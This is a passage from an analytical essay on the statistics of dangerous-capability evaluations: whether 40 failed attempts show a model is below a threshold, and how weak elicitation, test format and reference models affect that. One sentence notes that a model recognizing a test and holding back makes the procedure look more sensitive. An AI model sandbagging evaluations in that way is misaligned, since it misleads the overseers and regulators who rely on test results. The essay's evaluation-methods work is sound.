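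If the threshold is 5% and the acceptable rate is 1%, a failure adds 0.041 to the total and a success subtracts 1.61, so one success cancels 39 failures. The tester clears the model if the total reaches an upper limit and stops without clearing it if the total falls to a lower limit.

Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model at the threshold and a 13% chance of failing to clear one with a 1% success rate. The sequential test's upper limit is then ln(0.87/0.05), or 2.86, which a model reaches after 70 straight failures. A fixed-size test with about the same error rates needs 124 attempts and clears the model if no more than two succeed. If the model never succeeds, the sequential test therefore needs 44% fewer attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

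After 40 failures the total is 1.65, so a developer using this method would have continued testing. The method helps a developer keep costs down, but only if the developer sets the limits before the test. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so 70 attempts at the same eight tasks would not be enough.

The two researchers also provide corrections for testing several capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the threshold for four capabilities, and each independent test has a 5% chance of missing this, the chance of at least one false clearance is 19%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the error allowed in each test to 1.25%, which requires 86 clean attempts per test instead of 59. This makes a reassuring result harder to get, whereas the same correction made one easier to get in OpenAI's 2024 biology trial. A developer does not need the correction if it makes only the single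 claim that a model is below all four thresholds, because a model at or above any one of them would pass all four tests at most 5% of the time.

### The developer's answers

A developer may say that nobody can calculate the test's power because its threshold was described only in words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that capability thresholds "may be fairly abstract" and that testers have to measure performance on substitute tasks. This defence fails in the example because the developer's policy gives a rate of 5%. It would be much stronger if the policy had referred only to "substantial help with network attacks" and the 5% figure had come from the regulator's expert.

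The regulator would not then need an exact threshold. It could ask cybersecurity experts whether a model that succeeds in one attempt in ten fits the description. If they agree that it does, and the correlation between attempts was 0.5, the test did not rule out that the model fits the description, because the upper bound on its success rate was 16%. If the attempts were independent, the test excluded a 10% rate and the argument fails. It also fails if the experts reasonably disagree about the description. But the developer could hardly explain what the 40 failures showed without saying how many successes would have mattered.

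A more technical defence is that calculating power after a test is circular. Hoenig and Heisey correctly objected in 2001 to calculating power from a study's observed result. If a comparison of two groups gives a p-value of 0.05, the power calculated from the observed difference is about 50%, and if the p-value is 0.20, it is about 25%. Low "observed power" therefore only restates that the result was not significant. The calculation is absurd for a test with no successes, because it assumes a true success rate of 0%, which gives no chance of seeing a success however many attempts the developer makes.

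The objection does not apply to power against a rate fixed in advance. The 87% figure depends on the 5% threshold, the number of attempts and the assumption of independence, so the test result did not change it. The regulator's expert should still be careful with labels, because Kaur's template calls this figure "observed power" even though it uses an effect specified in advance, and a lawyer for the developer could exploit the name. It is safer to lead with the upper bound.

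The best defence is often that other evidence supported the conclusion. Experts may have read the model's attempts and found that it never got past the first step, or the model may have failed much easier tasks. Near the threshold, the conclusion has to rest mostly on such evidence. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, 40 failures in 40 attempts are only about twice as likely from a model with a 1% success rate as from one with a 5% rate. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the developer would need odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% sure of the lower rate, so the other evidence would have to shift the odds by a factor of about nine. If the attempts were independent, a factor of about four would be enough.

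UK AISI's template for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability combines test results with an explanation of why the tests are sufficient. UK AISI considers such an argument good for models with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as results approach a threshold. A developer that wrote such an explanation before the release is in a strong position. If its internal documents include only the 40 failures, and experts assembled the other evidence after the complaint, the regulator can argue that the developer did not rely on that evidence when it made its report.

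The developer may also argue that a larger test would have been disproportionate. The network's guidance accepts that cost matters and leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice. Adding attempts at the same eight tasks would indeed be inefficient. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5, the developer would need nearly 1,000 clean attempts at each task to exclude a 5% rate. It could instead use 26 different tasks with five attempts each, or 130 attempts in total, or 59 tasks with one attempt each.

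AISI reported an average cost of about $10 per attempt for its hacking tests, so the 90 extra attempts would cost about $900. The 18 new tasks would cost more, but AISI already had a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, so a suite of that size is feasible. The developer's argument is much stronger for tasks that take a skilled person weeks. But as in the pesticide dispute, a good reason for running a small test does not justify claiming what only a larger test could show.

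### When the sample is large but the elicitation is weak

A developer might respond to the complaint by making 4,000 attempts and seeing no successes. If the attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate falls to 0.07%. But that bound applies only to the developer's elicitation, not to a capable attacker's.

If weak elicitation cut the success rate to a fifth of what an attacker would achieve, and the developer knew this, it could multiply the upper bound by five. Forty independent failures would then exclude attacker success rates above 36%, and 400 would exclude rates above 3.7%, so a larger sample would help. But the developer cannot learn the size of the reduction from attempts that all failed, and weak elicitation may be reducing the success rate to zero. For example, if the developer stops every attempt before even a capable model could finish, 4,000 failures are no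 more informative than 40.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) takes this point further and concludes that tests cannot establish upper limits on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is the best possible. This is a fair warning about what a model might someday do with better tools, but it would be a poor basis for the complaint because it would count equally against every test, including the best one available. The regulator has a better case if it alleges that the developer used weaker elicitation than the attacker in the developer's own risk scenario could use.

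Changing a test's format can hide a difference in the same way. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. When the test's designers, SecureBio, required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer format may have been too easy to separate the two models. If so, thousands more questions in that format would only have confirmed the tie more precisely.

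Kaplan found a similar effect in a study of models' dispositions rather than their capabilities. After training a model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, Kaplan saw no change in its answers when it reasoned before replying. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share increased. A developer that tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change however many questions it used.

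As one remedy, Kaur proposes trying the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. The results would give an estimate of how often the procedure finds a capability that is present, which the 40 failures cannot give. If the reference model also failed all 40 attempts, the developer would know that its clean result was almost no evidence that its own model lacked the capability. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on acceptable ones, a single failure shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a passive set of prompts meant to detect a harm rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much.

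This works only if the reference model resembles the model under test. A model that recognizes the test and holds back will fail attempts that the reference model passed, so the procedure will look more sensitive than it is.

The International Network also recommends tuning prompts on 70% to 80% of a test's items and keeping the rest for the final result. With eight tasks, that would leave only about two. A regulator should hesitate to allege that the developer ignored this advice, because it mainly prevents inflated scores. If the developer tuned its prompts on the same eight tasks and the model still never succeeded, the failures are somewhat stronger evidence that the model can't do those tasks, but no stronger evidence about others.
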